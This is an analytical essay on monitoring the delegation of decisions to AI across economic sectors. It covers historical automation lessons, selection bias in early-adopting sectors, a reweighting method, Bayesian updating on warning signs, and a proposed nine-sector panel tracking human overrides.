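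Blaming the wrong technology is the hardest error to foresee, since the machine that matters may not exist yet. Bankers who feared for tellers' jobs in the 1960s were watching the cash machine, but the phone did more to reduce those jobs 40 years later. People monitoring automation can reduce this risk by tracking whether customers still need the service in its old form, for example by asking how they do their banking, instead of counting one kind of machine. Such a survey would not have predicted mobile banking, but it would have shown customers relying less on tellers, whatever the cause.

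| Case | Early sign | Lesson drawn at the time | What happened | Why they differed | Error, and whether a monitor could have avoided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers, 1960s | Banks installed cash machines | Tellers would lose their jobs | Jobs grew until about 2010, then fell | Banks opened more branches, and phones later reduced the need for them | Wrong technology; hardly avoidable |
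| Bank tellers, 2010s | Jobs had survived 40 years of cash machines | Automation moves workers instead of replacing them | Jobs fell by 39% from 2010 to 2025 | Banks stopped adding branches | False reassurance; avoidable soon after 2010 |
| Telephone operators, city by city | Jobs fell by 50–80% where customers began to dial | Operators elsewhere would lose their jobs too | They did | No difference: the same kind of machine replaced the same task | None |
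| Telephone operators, whole network | AT&T had mechanised over half by 1940 | The rest would take a few years | It took until 1978 | Small exchanges gained little from the switches | Wrong speed; partly avoidable |
| Radiologists | Software matched doctors at reading images | Stop training radiologists | Slightly more radiologists in 2019 than in 2016 | Reading images is only part of the job | False alarm, at least until 2019; avoidable |
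| 27 occupations named as vulnerable | Computers could do many of their tasks | Large job losses were near | Jobs grew by 7.5% from 2008 to 2018 | Demand grew, and few jobs consist of one task | False alarm for the group; avoidable |
| Telemarketers | Software could handle calls | Automation would replace them | Jobs halved from 2008 to 2018 | Caller ID and do-not-call registers mattered more | Wrong technology; avoidable by checking other causes |

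## Why the first sectors to automate differ from the rest

AT&T mechanised its most profitable telephone exchanges first, so the pace of those early conversions was a poor guide to the pace in the rest of the network. The sectors that automate first are likewise an unrepresentative sample of the economy, because firms automate where it is easiest or most profitable. To correct for this, anyone monitoring these sectors has to work out which features led them to automate early.

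### Six features that made automation easier

Automation saves money only if checking the machine's work costs less than having a person do it. Suppose a clerk takes 30 minutes to write a report and software drafts it in seconds. If the clerk can check the draft in 5 minutes, the firm saves 25 minutes. If checking means repeating the research and then correcting the draft, it might take 35 minutes, and the firm loses 5 minutes. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) use the cost of checking to explain why the first widely adopted AI systems produced chat replies, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds.

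The early sectors also had information that a computer could already read. A stock order is a price and a number of shares, while much of what a nurse knows comes from looking at a patient or talking to a relative. Somebody has to record such information before a machine can use it. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory et al., 2025) found that businesses using Claude for complex tasks tended to supply long inputs, and concluded that firms with scattered information may have to reorganise and digitise it first.

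Firms can let a machine act first and check its work afterwards when mistakes are easy to undo. A platform can restore a deleted post, and a programmer can reverse a faulty change, but many surgical errors are permanent. Small mistakes can still add up if nobody stops the machine. In 2012, faulty trading software cost Knight Capital more than $400 million in 45 minutes.

Large buyers can spread the cost of a new system over more cases. If a system costs $1 million to set up and saves $1 per case, a platform like TikTok, which restricted content nearly two million times a day in late 2023, would recover the cost within a day, while a dentist with 3,000 appointments a year would need more than 300 years. In Census data charted in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026), 40.7% of US firms with at least 250 employees recently used AI, compared with 23.8% of those with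 20 to 49. When a few companies do most of a sector's work, a few managers can also change the whole sector, as they did at YouTube and Meta.

Licensing and liability slow automation. If the law requires a doctor's signature, software can save only part of the doctor's time, and a firm that customers could sue for heavy damages has a reason to keep a person responsible. Gan therefore assumes that some human evaluation will remain however good AI becomes, but does not test this. Content moderators and call-centre agents need no licence, and a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline only about C$812.

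Rules can also favour machines directly. Regulation NMS stopped protecting share prices that only a person could trade against, and the NYSE automated soon afterwards. The table gives a rough judgement of which features each early sector had.

| Feature | Stock trading | Content moderation | Translation | Customer service | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results cheap to check | Yes, against market prices | Partly, because context matters | Not for a client who reads only one of the languages | Partly, because wrong refusals stay hidden | Mostly, by running tests |
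| Digital inputs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Small or reversible errors | Single orders, but not a faulty program | Mostly | Depends on the text | Mostly | Mostly |
| Few large buyers | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Weak licensing and liability | No | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly |
| Favourable rules | Yes, from 2005 | Yes, through pressure to act quickly | No | No | No |

Digital inputs come closest to being shared by all five sectors. Translation automated early even though it had many small buyers, some of whom could not read both languages. Easy checking is therefore not essential, perhaps because clients who cannot see the mistakes are satisfied with a low price. Five sectors are too few to calculate how much each of the six features contributed.

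### Why the rest may be slower

Economists have tried to explain which tasks machines take over first. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu separates tasks that are easy for AI to learn from those that are hard. An easy task, such as boiling an egg, has a clear measure of success and a simple link between action and result. A hard task, such as diagnosing a persistent cough, depends on many details of the situation and has no objective measure of success to learn from.

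Acemoglu noted that early studies of AI's benefits mostly covered easy tasks. He therefore lowered his forecast of the total ten-year productivity gain from at most 0.66% to less than 0.53%. Anyone using early-automated sectors to predict how much control humans will keep elsewhere needs to make a similar correction.

Catalini and colleagues argue that which work is automated first depends on whether anyone can measure the result, however much training or prestige the work involves. They compare the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing gets cheaper, with the cost of verifying the result, which depends on scarce human time. Firms can automate safely when both costs are low. If automating is cheap but verifying is too expensive, competition may lead firms to automate anyway, which the paper calls the "runaway risk zone".

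This theory suggests that a monitor who relies on the early sectors could overestimate how much other sectors will delegate, because work in the early sectors is unusually easy to check. The monitor could also underestimate the risks of that delegation, because people in later sectors may be unable to check what the machines do.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a model in which a product's tasks cannot easily replace one another, so the slowest tasks, which they call weak links, limit output. Software might draw up the plans for a house in a minute, but the concrete still takes days to set. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that the large economic gains from AI will not come until the vast majority of weak links are automated.

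The model also has a selection effect, because Jones and Tonetti assume that firms on average automate the tasks with the highest labour costs. These are the tasks that people do slowly, not necessarily those that well-paid people do. People do the remaining tasks relatively efficiently, so automating them saves less. However, a weak link limits output, not the number of decisions that machines make. In share trading, people still choose most long-term investments, but programs make nearly all the decisions that follow.

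In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI spreads only as fast as organisations can adapt to it, and especially slowly where mistakes could endanger people. A hospital, for example, needs evidence that a system works on its own patients, which takes time to collect even if the system did well in tests. Trading, where mistakes cost money rather than lives, automated early despite strict rules, so heavy regulation alone does not make adoption slow.

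Better AI might quickly remove the obstacle when a task is hard to learn or measure, but it might change little for years when the obstacle is a licence, a regulator's caution or a hospital's procedures. The evidence so far shows clearly that AI use is concentrated, but not which kind of obstacle matters more.

### Where people use AI so far

In *Who Delegates to AI?*, Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) looked for tasks that people had set up an AI agent to do repeatedly. They collected skill files, which are written instructions for doing a particular task, from the code-sharing website GitHub. After removing duplicates and files that were unusable, not in English or unrelated to work, they had 887,568 files.

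They then used a language model to convert descriptions of the files and about 18,000 task descriptions from O\*NET into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. An occupation scores higher the more closely its tasks resemble the files on average. Computer programmers scored highest, at 0.191, followed by software testers and management analysts. Roofers scored 0.058, and oral surgeons scored the lowest of all 748 occupations, at 0.041.

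Lee and colleagues compared the top half of their ranking with the occupations that Frey and Osborne rated as high-risk in 2013. They divided the number of occupations in both groups by the number in at least one, which gave 0.33. That is about what chance would produce, because if each group contained half of all occupations and the two were unrelated, a quarter would be in both and three quarters in at least one, and 0.25 ÷ 0.75 = 0.33. The 2013 ratings were almost useless for predicting where people would set up agents, though the relationship was not inverse.

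Among occupations that require a bachelor's degree or less, better-paid ones scored higher. At the bachelor's level, twice the pay was associated with a score about 0.025 higher, nearly the gap between occupations at the 25th and 75th percentiles. Among occupations that require a master's degree or more, twice the pay was associated with a score about 0.013 lower. This negative association remained after the researchers controlled for how much of each occupation's work existing AI tools could speed up.

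The fall at the top could mean that experts rely on judgement they cannot write down as instructions, or that they could write it down but prefer to keep control of their work. Lee and colleagues cannot tell which from data for a single period. They suggest that the first explanation is more likely if the gap narrows as agents improve, and that the second gains support if the gap persists. Some of the lowest scorers, such as dentists and dermatologists, also work with their hands, as roofers do, so licensing is not the only possible reason for their low scores.

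The files come mostly from technically skilled early adopters, and a published file doesn't show how often anyone used it. A second collection of about 53,000 files from another marketplace gave similar results, but its contributors may be just as unusual.

Records of conversations with AI show an even sharper concentration. Appel and colleagues found that the most-used fifth of task categories made up 87.3% of use on Claude's website and app, and 89.5% among businesses that connect Claude to their own software. Some categories see little use because the tasks are rare. For others, the researchers suggest that a single obstacle may prevent use, such as data the firm cannot access or a missing approval.

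This concentration may ease as AI spreads. Coding made up more than half of Claude use in India but about a third worldwide, and countries with more use per person had a wider mix of uses. That comparison covers different countries at one time, so it does not prove that the mix in any one country will widen as its use grows.

*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) analyzed conversations with older versions of ChatGPT and found that only 0.4% of occupations used AI in at least three quarters of their tasks. Legal services had the lowest use of any white-collar field. This fits the idea that licensing and liability slow adoption, but lawyers may also have avoided entering confidential information into a service that collected conversations for research.

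Firms' survey answers show the same order of sectors. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 39.7% of firms in the information sector and 33.9% in finance and insurance reported using AI in early May 2026, compared with about 14% in retail and 19.8% of all firms. Agriculture, transport and construction also use AI less, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*.

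These figures measure adoption, which is much broader than delegation. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking about any business function, so a firm that uses AI only to draft emails now counts. Figures from before and after the change are not comparable. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, finds that 57% of firms using AI use it in three or fewer business functions and 66% use it only to assist people with tasks.

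### One model for every sector

General-purpose AI may make the differences between sectors matter less, because office workers in any sector can describe almost any task to an agent in ordinary language. Lee and colleagues note that individuals wrote the skill files without the purchasing process and technical integration that new workplace software usually requires. If the technology adapts to the task, firms have less need to reorganise before they use it.

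AI use is growing quickly in some sectors that might have been slow to adopt it, such as health care, which depends on licensed staff. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that the share of health care businesses using AI rose from 18.1% in November 2025 to 27.6% in early October 2026, while the share of all businesses rose from 17.3% to 24.6%. In the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), workers in finance and professional services report the most use of generative AI, but use grew fastest in manufacturing. These figures don't show that hospitals or factories have handed important decisions to AI, because both also have plenty of office work where it could be used.

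The order in which sectors adopt AI has also been stable. Gan used a 2018 government survey of 19 private sectors, in which the share of firms using AI in 2017 ranged from 1.5% in agriculture to 7.1% in information. Across sectors, these shares, from five years before ChatGPT, have a correlation of 0.89 with the shares in 2025–26.

A stable order doesn't mean that the later sectors will reach the same level as the first. If AI use tripled everywhere, agriculture would rise to 4.5% and information to 21.3%. The correlation between earlier and later adoption would be perfect, but the gap would grow from 5.6 to 16.8 percentage points. The order also looks less stable when 2017 adoption is measured by the share of employees at AI-using firms. That share correlates only 0.32 with later adoption, because it mainly reflects a few large firms in retail, transport and manufacturing.

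Gan also found that sectors with more AI-using firms used more cloud computing (correlation 0.92) and specialised software (0.90). The early AI sectors may have led simply because they were already digital. This helps anyone monitoring automation predict which sectors come next, but it also supports the view that the early ones are unusual. A sector's early use of AI did not clearly predict job losses either. From 2022 to 2025, jobs that consist mostly of producing work instead of judging it grew more slowly in sectors that had more AI-using firms in 2017, but this link disappeared once Gan accounted for software use.

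### Correcting a sector reading

A monitor can reduce the selection problem by reweighting, much as UNAIDS and WHO used household surveys to correct the HIV figures from clinics. The monitor divides the sentinel sector's decisions into kinds, measures how often machines make each kind, and averages those rates, weighting each kind by its share of decisions in the whole economy.

Suppose there are only two kinds of decision, those that are easy to check and those that are not. Machines make 60% of the first kind and 10% of the second, and the easy kind makes up a share *c* of all decisions. The decision share is then:

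decision share = *c* × 60% + (1 − *c*) × 10%

If 80% of the sentinel sector's decisions are easy to check, its decision share is 50%. If only 30% of the economy's decisions are easy to check, the economy's share is 25%. Applying the sentinel sector's figure to the economy would therefore give twice the true share.

The correction relies heavily on the 10% figure for hard-to-check decisions, which is the hardest to measure. Only a fifth of the sentinel's decisions are hard to check, so an error of five percentage points in that figure changes the sentinel's reading by just one point. In the economy, where 70% of decisions are hard to check, the same error changes the estimate by 3.5 points.

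Someone also has to sort the decisions, and many are hard to classify. When Gan classified papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, about 52% made claims that others could in principle check by rerunning code, and 12% relied on proofs that a reader has to judge. More than a third fit neither description.

The calculation also assumes that firms treat the same kind of decision alike in every sector. If licensing and liability halved the delegation of easily checked decisions outside the sentinel sector, from 60% to 30%, the economy's share would be 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 10% = 16%, and even the corrected estimate of 25% would be too high. A monitor can allow for this by also grouping decisions by licensing, but each group would then contain fewer cases.

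The correction fails most seriously when AI learns to check work that only people could check before. Catalini and colleagues expect AI to keep making more work automatable by turning things nobody used to measure into data, but they expect people's capacity to check the results to lag behind. If AI nevertheless learns to do the checking, half of the decisions that were hard to check could become easy to check, for example, and firms would then delegate them at the higher rate.

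| | Easy to check | Decision share |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel sector, before | 80% | 50% |
| Sentinel sector, after | 90% | 55% |
| Whole economy, before | 30% | 25% |
| Whole economy, after | 65% | 42.5% |

The sentinel's decision share rises by only 5 points while the economy's rises by 17.5, because most of the sentinel's work was already easy to check. A monitor who kept using the old 30% would estimate the economy's share at about 25%, far below its true level.

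Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, since both systems may miss the same mistakes. Firms that trusted faulty checks would delegate just as much as firms whose checks worked, so a monitor could not tell them apart using only the share of decisions they delegate. The monitor would notice the increase in delegation sooner in a field with many hard-to-check decisions, such as legal advice, than in the sectors that automated first.

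## Turning sector readings into a forecast for the economy

A corrected reading shows how much firms delegate to AI now. To forecast how much they will delegate later, a monitor also needs a prediction precise enough to be proved wrong, and a rule for how much each new reading should change that prediction.

### What to write down first

The monitor starts by naming a sector and a date. Nobody can check the claim that AI will take over office work, because it doesn't specify which work or when. A checkable version might be that by the end of 2031, software will decide most routine cases at US accounting firms without a person looking at each one. The monitor then has to define "routine", for example as classifying any expense below $10,000.

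For each sentinel, the monitor next writes down what it should show if delegation is spreading towards accounting, and what it should show if it isn't. In software, if delegation were spreading, people would probably comment on a smaller share of code changes. But that share could also fall without any spread to other sectors, because AI produces more code than reviewers can read. A sign that is equally likely in both cases gives no evidence about whether delegation is spreading. Writing down both predictions before looking at the data helps the monitor find such signs in time to replace them.

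The monitor also picks comparison sectors that it expects to change late or not at all. They serve the same purpose as the random group in the Harvard flu study. If courts start to delegate in the same year as customer service, then customer service was not an early sign of change in courts. If the figures jump in every sector in the same quarter, the cause may be a new survey question.

In the calibration survey, randomly chosen firms answer the four questions of a sector reading so that the monitor can reweight the sentinels' figures. The target sector needs a large enough sample of its own. A survey of 400 firms can measure a share near 50% to within about five percentage points, but if only 20 of them are accounting firms, the margin for accounting is about 22 points. The survey should therefore deliberately include more accounting firms.

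Finally, the monitor publishes the forecast and later records whether it was right. A forecast for 2031 can't be checked for five years, so the monitor should add questions that can be answered sooner, such as whether software will decide a tenth of routine cases by the end of 2027. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends questions that resolve within six to 24 months. This RAND report, which language models drafted and researchers checked, reviews forecasts of AI that could do most economically valuable work as well as people.

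Feedback of this kind has helped some forecasters. In an experiment that Sarma and colleagues describe, AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records on other questions) predicted AI's scores on standard tests between 2021 and 2023. Both groups guessed too low. By the second year the AI experts had improved, but the superforecasters were still guessing too low. However, someone who predicts next year's scores well may still be bad at five-year forecasts about a whole sector.

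### How much one sign is worth

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a sign supports a forecast. It is the chance of seeing the sign if the forecast is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the forecast is false. To use it, the monitor converts the forecast's probability into odds, multiplies the odds by the ratio, and converts the result back into a probability.

The numbers in this example are made up. Before looking at any sentinel, the monitor thinks there is a 20% chance that machines will decide most routine accounting cases within five years, so the odds are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. A sentinel sign has an 80% chance of appearing if that will happen and a 50% chance if it won't, so the likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.50 = 1.6. When the sign appears, the odds rise to 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.40, and the forecast rises to 0.40/1.40, or about 29%.

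| What the monitor observes | Likelihood ratio | New forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The sign appears | 1.6 | 29% |
| The sign does not appear | 0.20/0.50 = 0.4 | 9% |
| Four signs appear, each for its own reasons | 1.6⁴ = 6.6 | 62% |
| Four signs appear, all from the same cause | About 1.6 | About 29% |

The last two rows differ because multiplying the ratios assumes that the signs are independent. Suppose the four sentinel companies all use the same language model, and its developer releases a better version. All four may then delegate more within months, so the monitor should expect the other three signs after seeing the first. Signs from four sectors that share one model are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

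Sharing a model also makes the sectors more fragile. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) attributes humanity's past resilience to having many parts that did not all fail for the same reasons. To see how far the sectors depend on one another, the monitor can ask firms which models they use and count the warning signs by supplier. If two developers supply all four sectors, it can reasonably count at most two independent signs, which gives a forecast of 39%.

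The result also depends heavily on the 50% figure, which is a judgement because there are few past cases to calculate it from. If each sign had a 70% chance of appearing anyway, even four independent signs would raise the forecast only to 30%.

A sign is much more useful if it would rarely appear when wider delegation wasn't coming. Suppose insurers agreed to cover mistakes by accounting software that nobody supervises. If this had an 80% chance of happening when delegation was coming and a 10% chance when it wasn't, it would be eight times as likely in the first case, and this sign alone would raise the forecast of delegation from 20% to 67%. Such signs are more likely to come from the target sector itself, or from businesses that serve it, than from an early-automated sector with little connection to it, but they may also come later.

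### Whether the warning comes in time

Whether a lead time is long enough depends on how much time is needed to respond. Suppose a sign appears in the sentinel sectors three years before machines decide most routine cases in the target sector. A yearly survey might take six months to pick it up, and the statistical office might need another six months to publish the results, which would leave two years to respond.

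With two years' warning, a regulator who can tighten an existing rule within a year has time to act, but a legislature may not. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, but the Act's oversight duties for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027, about three and a half years later. A law that took as long would come 18 months too late. If the monitor waited for a second yearly survey to rule out a false alarm, the regulator would have no time to spare.

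More frequent readings would save some months but cannot make up for a slow response. Sarma and colleagues point out that better unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take years of legislative and administrative work, so governments have to start before they can see job losses. A sentinel is therefore more useful for deciding whether to complete and use such programmes than for deciding whether to begin designing them.

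Sarma and colleagues advise against "trip wires", or advance agreements that a certain reading will trigger a certain policy, because thresholds are hard to set, people dispute what it means to cross one, and the right response depends on circumstances. They note that AI has already passed several milestones, such as professional exams, without any of them causing a dramatic change in policy. But they want clear triggers for reassessment. For example, a government could commit to reviewing its plans within 60 days of a forecast passing 50%, without committing to a particular outcome.

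### What existing trackers count

The website *Tracking AI Influence* comes closest to the concerns of the disempowerment argument, but influence is much broader than decision authority. A machine can influence what people buy or believe without making any decisions, so a forecast for accounting would still need a figure for AI's authority over a particular kind of decision.

Sarma and colleagues propose tracking five areas: AI's reasoning on unfamiliar problems, its role in AI research, its economic value, spending on computing, and abilities that matter for national security. Most of these concern AI's abilities, costs or earnings, and only its role in AI research comes close to addressing who makes decisions.

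The review suggests that planners who expect slow progress should reconsider if AI systems "substantially" automate more than half of AI research. By Anthropic's own index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, but it led or collaborated on more than 90%. Whether Anthropic has passed that threshold depends on whether work counts as substantially automated when a person still makes the decisions.

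*The Iceberg Index* calculates that current AI can perform skills worth 11.7% of US wages, compared with 2.2% in the computing and technology jobs where adoption is already visible. The paper compares its index to a map of earthquake zones, which shows where the danger is but not when an earthquake will happen. A monitor could use the index to find sectors with room for more automation, but not to tell whether automation has begun.

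Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make and how much money AI spends without supervision. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, predict that where companies make AI easier to deploy without strengthening limits on its authority, AI systems will initiate a growing share of decisions and people will intervene less often.

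The paper is theoretical, but it describes how to test the prediction. In software operations, researchers could count the releases, repairs and changes to access rights that AI tools start, and how often people override them. In finance, they could check whether trades, loans or fraud decisions become practically impossible to reverse before anyone has properly reviewed them.

Counts of delegated tasks and human overrides are rare because the data are hard to get. *The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) uses only figures such as investment, adoption and robot numbers, partly because comparable worldwide data on delegated tasks and overrides do not yet exist.

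Developers have some of the missing data. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* describes how the company can follow whole sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent, to study how long the agent runs without a person intervening and what leads people to interrupt it. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users more often let the agent proceed without approving each action, but also interrupt it more often when something looks unusual. People can therefore review a smaller share of actions while supervising the important cases more closely, and a monitor who recorded only approvals would miss this. However, users of one product may not be typical.

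Other efforts measure people or models instead of sectors. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) searches conversations with AI assistants for users who treat the AI as an authority or let it script personal decisions. Benjamin Boudreaux told RAND that he and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" to assess how each new model might affect human decision-making. These audits could show that a model makes delegation more likely, but a monitor would still have to check whether firms had delegated.

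### A panel of nine sectors

A small panel could combine the five sectors that automated early with four that should lag. The EU's AI Act is a useful source for the second group because it identifies sectors where decisions seriously affect people. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) lists employment, credit, justice and education among them. Courts and schools are plausible laggards, but credit is less suitable because lenders have relied on automated scores for years.

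Hospital diagnosis and air traffic control add two sectors in which mistakes can kill. Air traffic control also has unusually clear rules about authority. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives an example in which controllers and their supervisors can immediately ignore or override AI recommendations and switch off a system that malfunctions. If an air traffic service withdrew one of these powers, the monitor could record the date.

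| Sector | Figures needed | Who holds them | Disclosure required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock trading | Orders that automatic limits blocked; time taken to stop a program in drills | Brokers and trading firms | Regulators publish totals from firms' yearly reviews |
| Content moderation | Posts that software examined and left up; automated decisions that a person later checked | Platforms | Platforms add both to their EU reports |
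| Translation | Words that began as a machine draft; time spent revising them | Agencies and public translation services | Public clients require the figures in their contracts |
| Customer service | Refunds and refusals by bots; how often staff changed them | Companies and their call-centre suppliers | Consumer regulators collect yearly figures |
| Software and AI research | Share of tasks that AI led; share of changes that a person examined | AI developers and software companies | Outside evaluators inspect the records |
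| Courts | Cases in which software suggested an outcome; how often judges departed from it | Court administrations | Courts publish yearly totals |
| Schools | Marks that software gave; how often teachers changed them | Schools and exam boards | Education ministries collect yearly figures |
| Hospital diagnosis | Doctors' answers before and after seeing the software's | Hospitals and software suppliers | Hospitals share anonymised records with health regulators |
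| Air traffic control | Overrides; time taken to return to manual control in drills | Air traffic services | Safety regulators publish totals |

The hospital figures compare two answers because a doctor's signature shows little about who made the diagnosis. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Of the errors they made with AI assistance, 45.5% came from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends judging oversight by whether people detect problems, how well they intervene and whether the system recovers, rather than just by whether there is an approval step.

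The drills follow a recommendation by Moon and Boudreaux that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. An air traffic service that took 10 minutes to return to manual control one year and 40 minutes the next would have lost some of that ability.

Public bodies could provide the figures for courts and schools, but companies hold most of the other data, and the AI Act will not necessarily make them publish it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* explains that the Act requires a person to be able to override a high-risk system but does not require a person to be present, and that the ability to override is not evidence that anyone does. Until the Act's duties start, contracts are the main way to establish whether human backup exists in practice. A hospital buying diagnostic software, for example, could make regular reports on overrides a condition of the sale.

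AI developers are harder to monitor because their most informative records, such as logs of who wrote and approved each change, would also help competitors. Sarma and colleagues expect companies to be reluctant to share such figures individually. They suggest that developers agree on a standard format now and later share totals with regulators through a trusted group. A monitor would need only the totals and a way for an outsider to check them against a sample of records.

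### How the watch could fail

The easiest way to produce a false warning is to choose the sentinels after seeing the results. Suppose a monitor follows eight independent sectors, and each has a 50% chance of showing the warning sign even if delegation is not spreading. There is a 64% chance that at least four will show it. A monitor who presented four of those sectors as the sentinels would report a forecast of 62%, as in the example above.

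Including the four sectors that did not show the sign turns the same data into evidence against delegation. If delegation were coming, about six of the eight sectors should have shown the sign, but only four did. The likelihood ratio is (0.8⁴ × 0.2⁴)/0.5⁸ = 0.17, and the forecast drops from 20% to 4%. The monitor should therefore publish its list of sectors before collecting data and report every sector on it each time. A sector added later can count only from the date it joins.

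Drifting definitions are harder to prevent, because some changes are improvements. When AI starts to run whole projects, for example, counting code changes may no longer make sense. The monitor can measure the same year under both the old and new definitions. If software decided 30% of cases by the old definition and 40% by the new one, ten points of any later rise from the old figure come from the change of definition. If a company won't provide both figures, the monitor should treat the new figures as a separate series.

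Companies that report for publicity can distort the monitoring of early-automated sectors without publishing anything false. This has already happened in AI testing. Sarma and colleagues describe how OpenAI paid for a mathematics benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions, an arrangement that became public only on the day the company announced its new model's score. Meta entered a conversation-tuned version of a model in a public ranking but released a different version. Outside tests often give much lower scores than developers report.

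If a company preparing to sell shares has a 90% chance of boasting about automation whether or not delegation is spreading, the boast has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the forecast. An announcement against the company's interest, such as an admission that it had to take decisions back from its software, deserves more weight.

A published warning can also change what it forecasts. Gordon Moore's prediction about the growing power of computer chips became a target for the industry, and he later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The forecast for accounting could likewise encourage firms to delegate. It could also lead a regulator to require human review, in which case the forecast could turn out wrong because the regulator acted on it.

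A warning can prompt action that changes the outcome it predicts. The monitor can partly account for this by publishing conditional forecasts, such as a 60% chance of wider delegation if no new rule takes effect and 25% if a law requires a person to review each case. It would then score only the forecast whose condition was met. The monitor should also record who responded to the warning and when, and compare the outcome with similar countries where nobody acted. It will still be difficult to separate the warning's effect from its accuracy, because the places that respond may be those where delegation was already advancing fastest.
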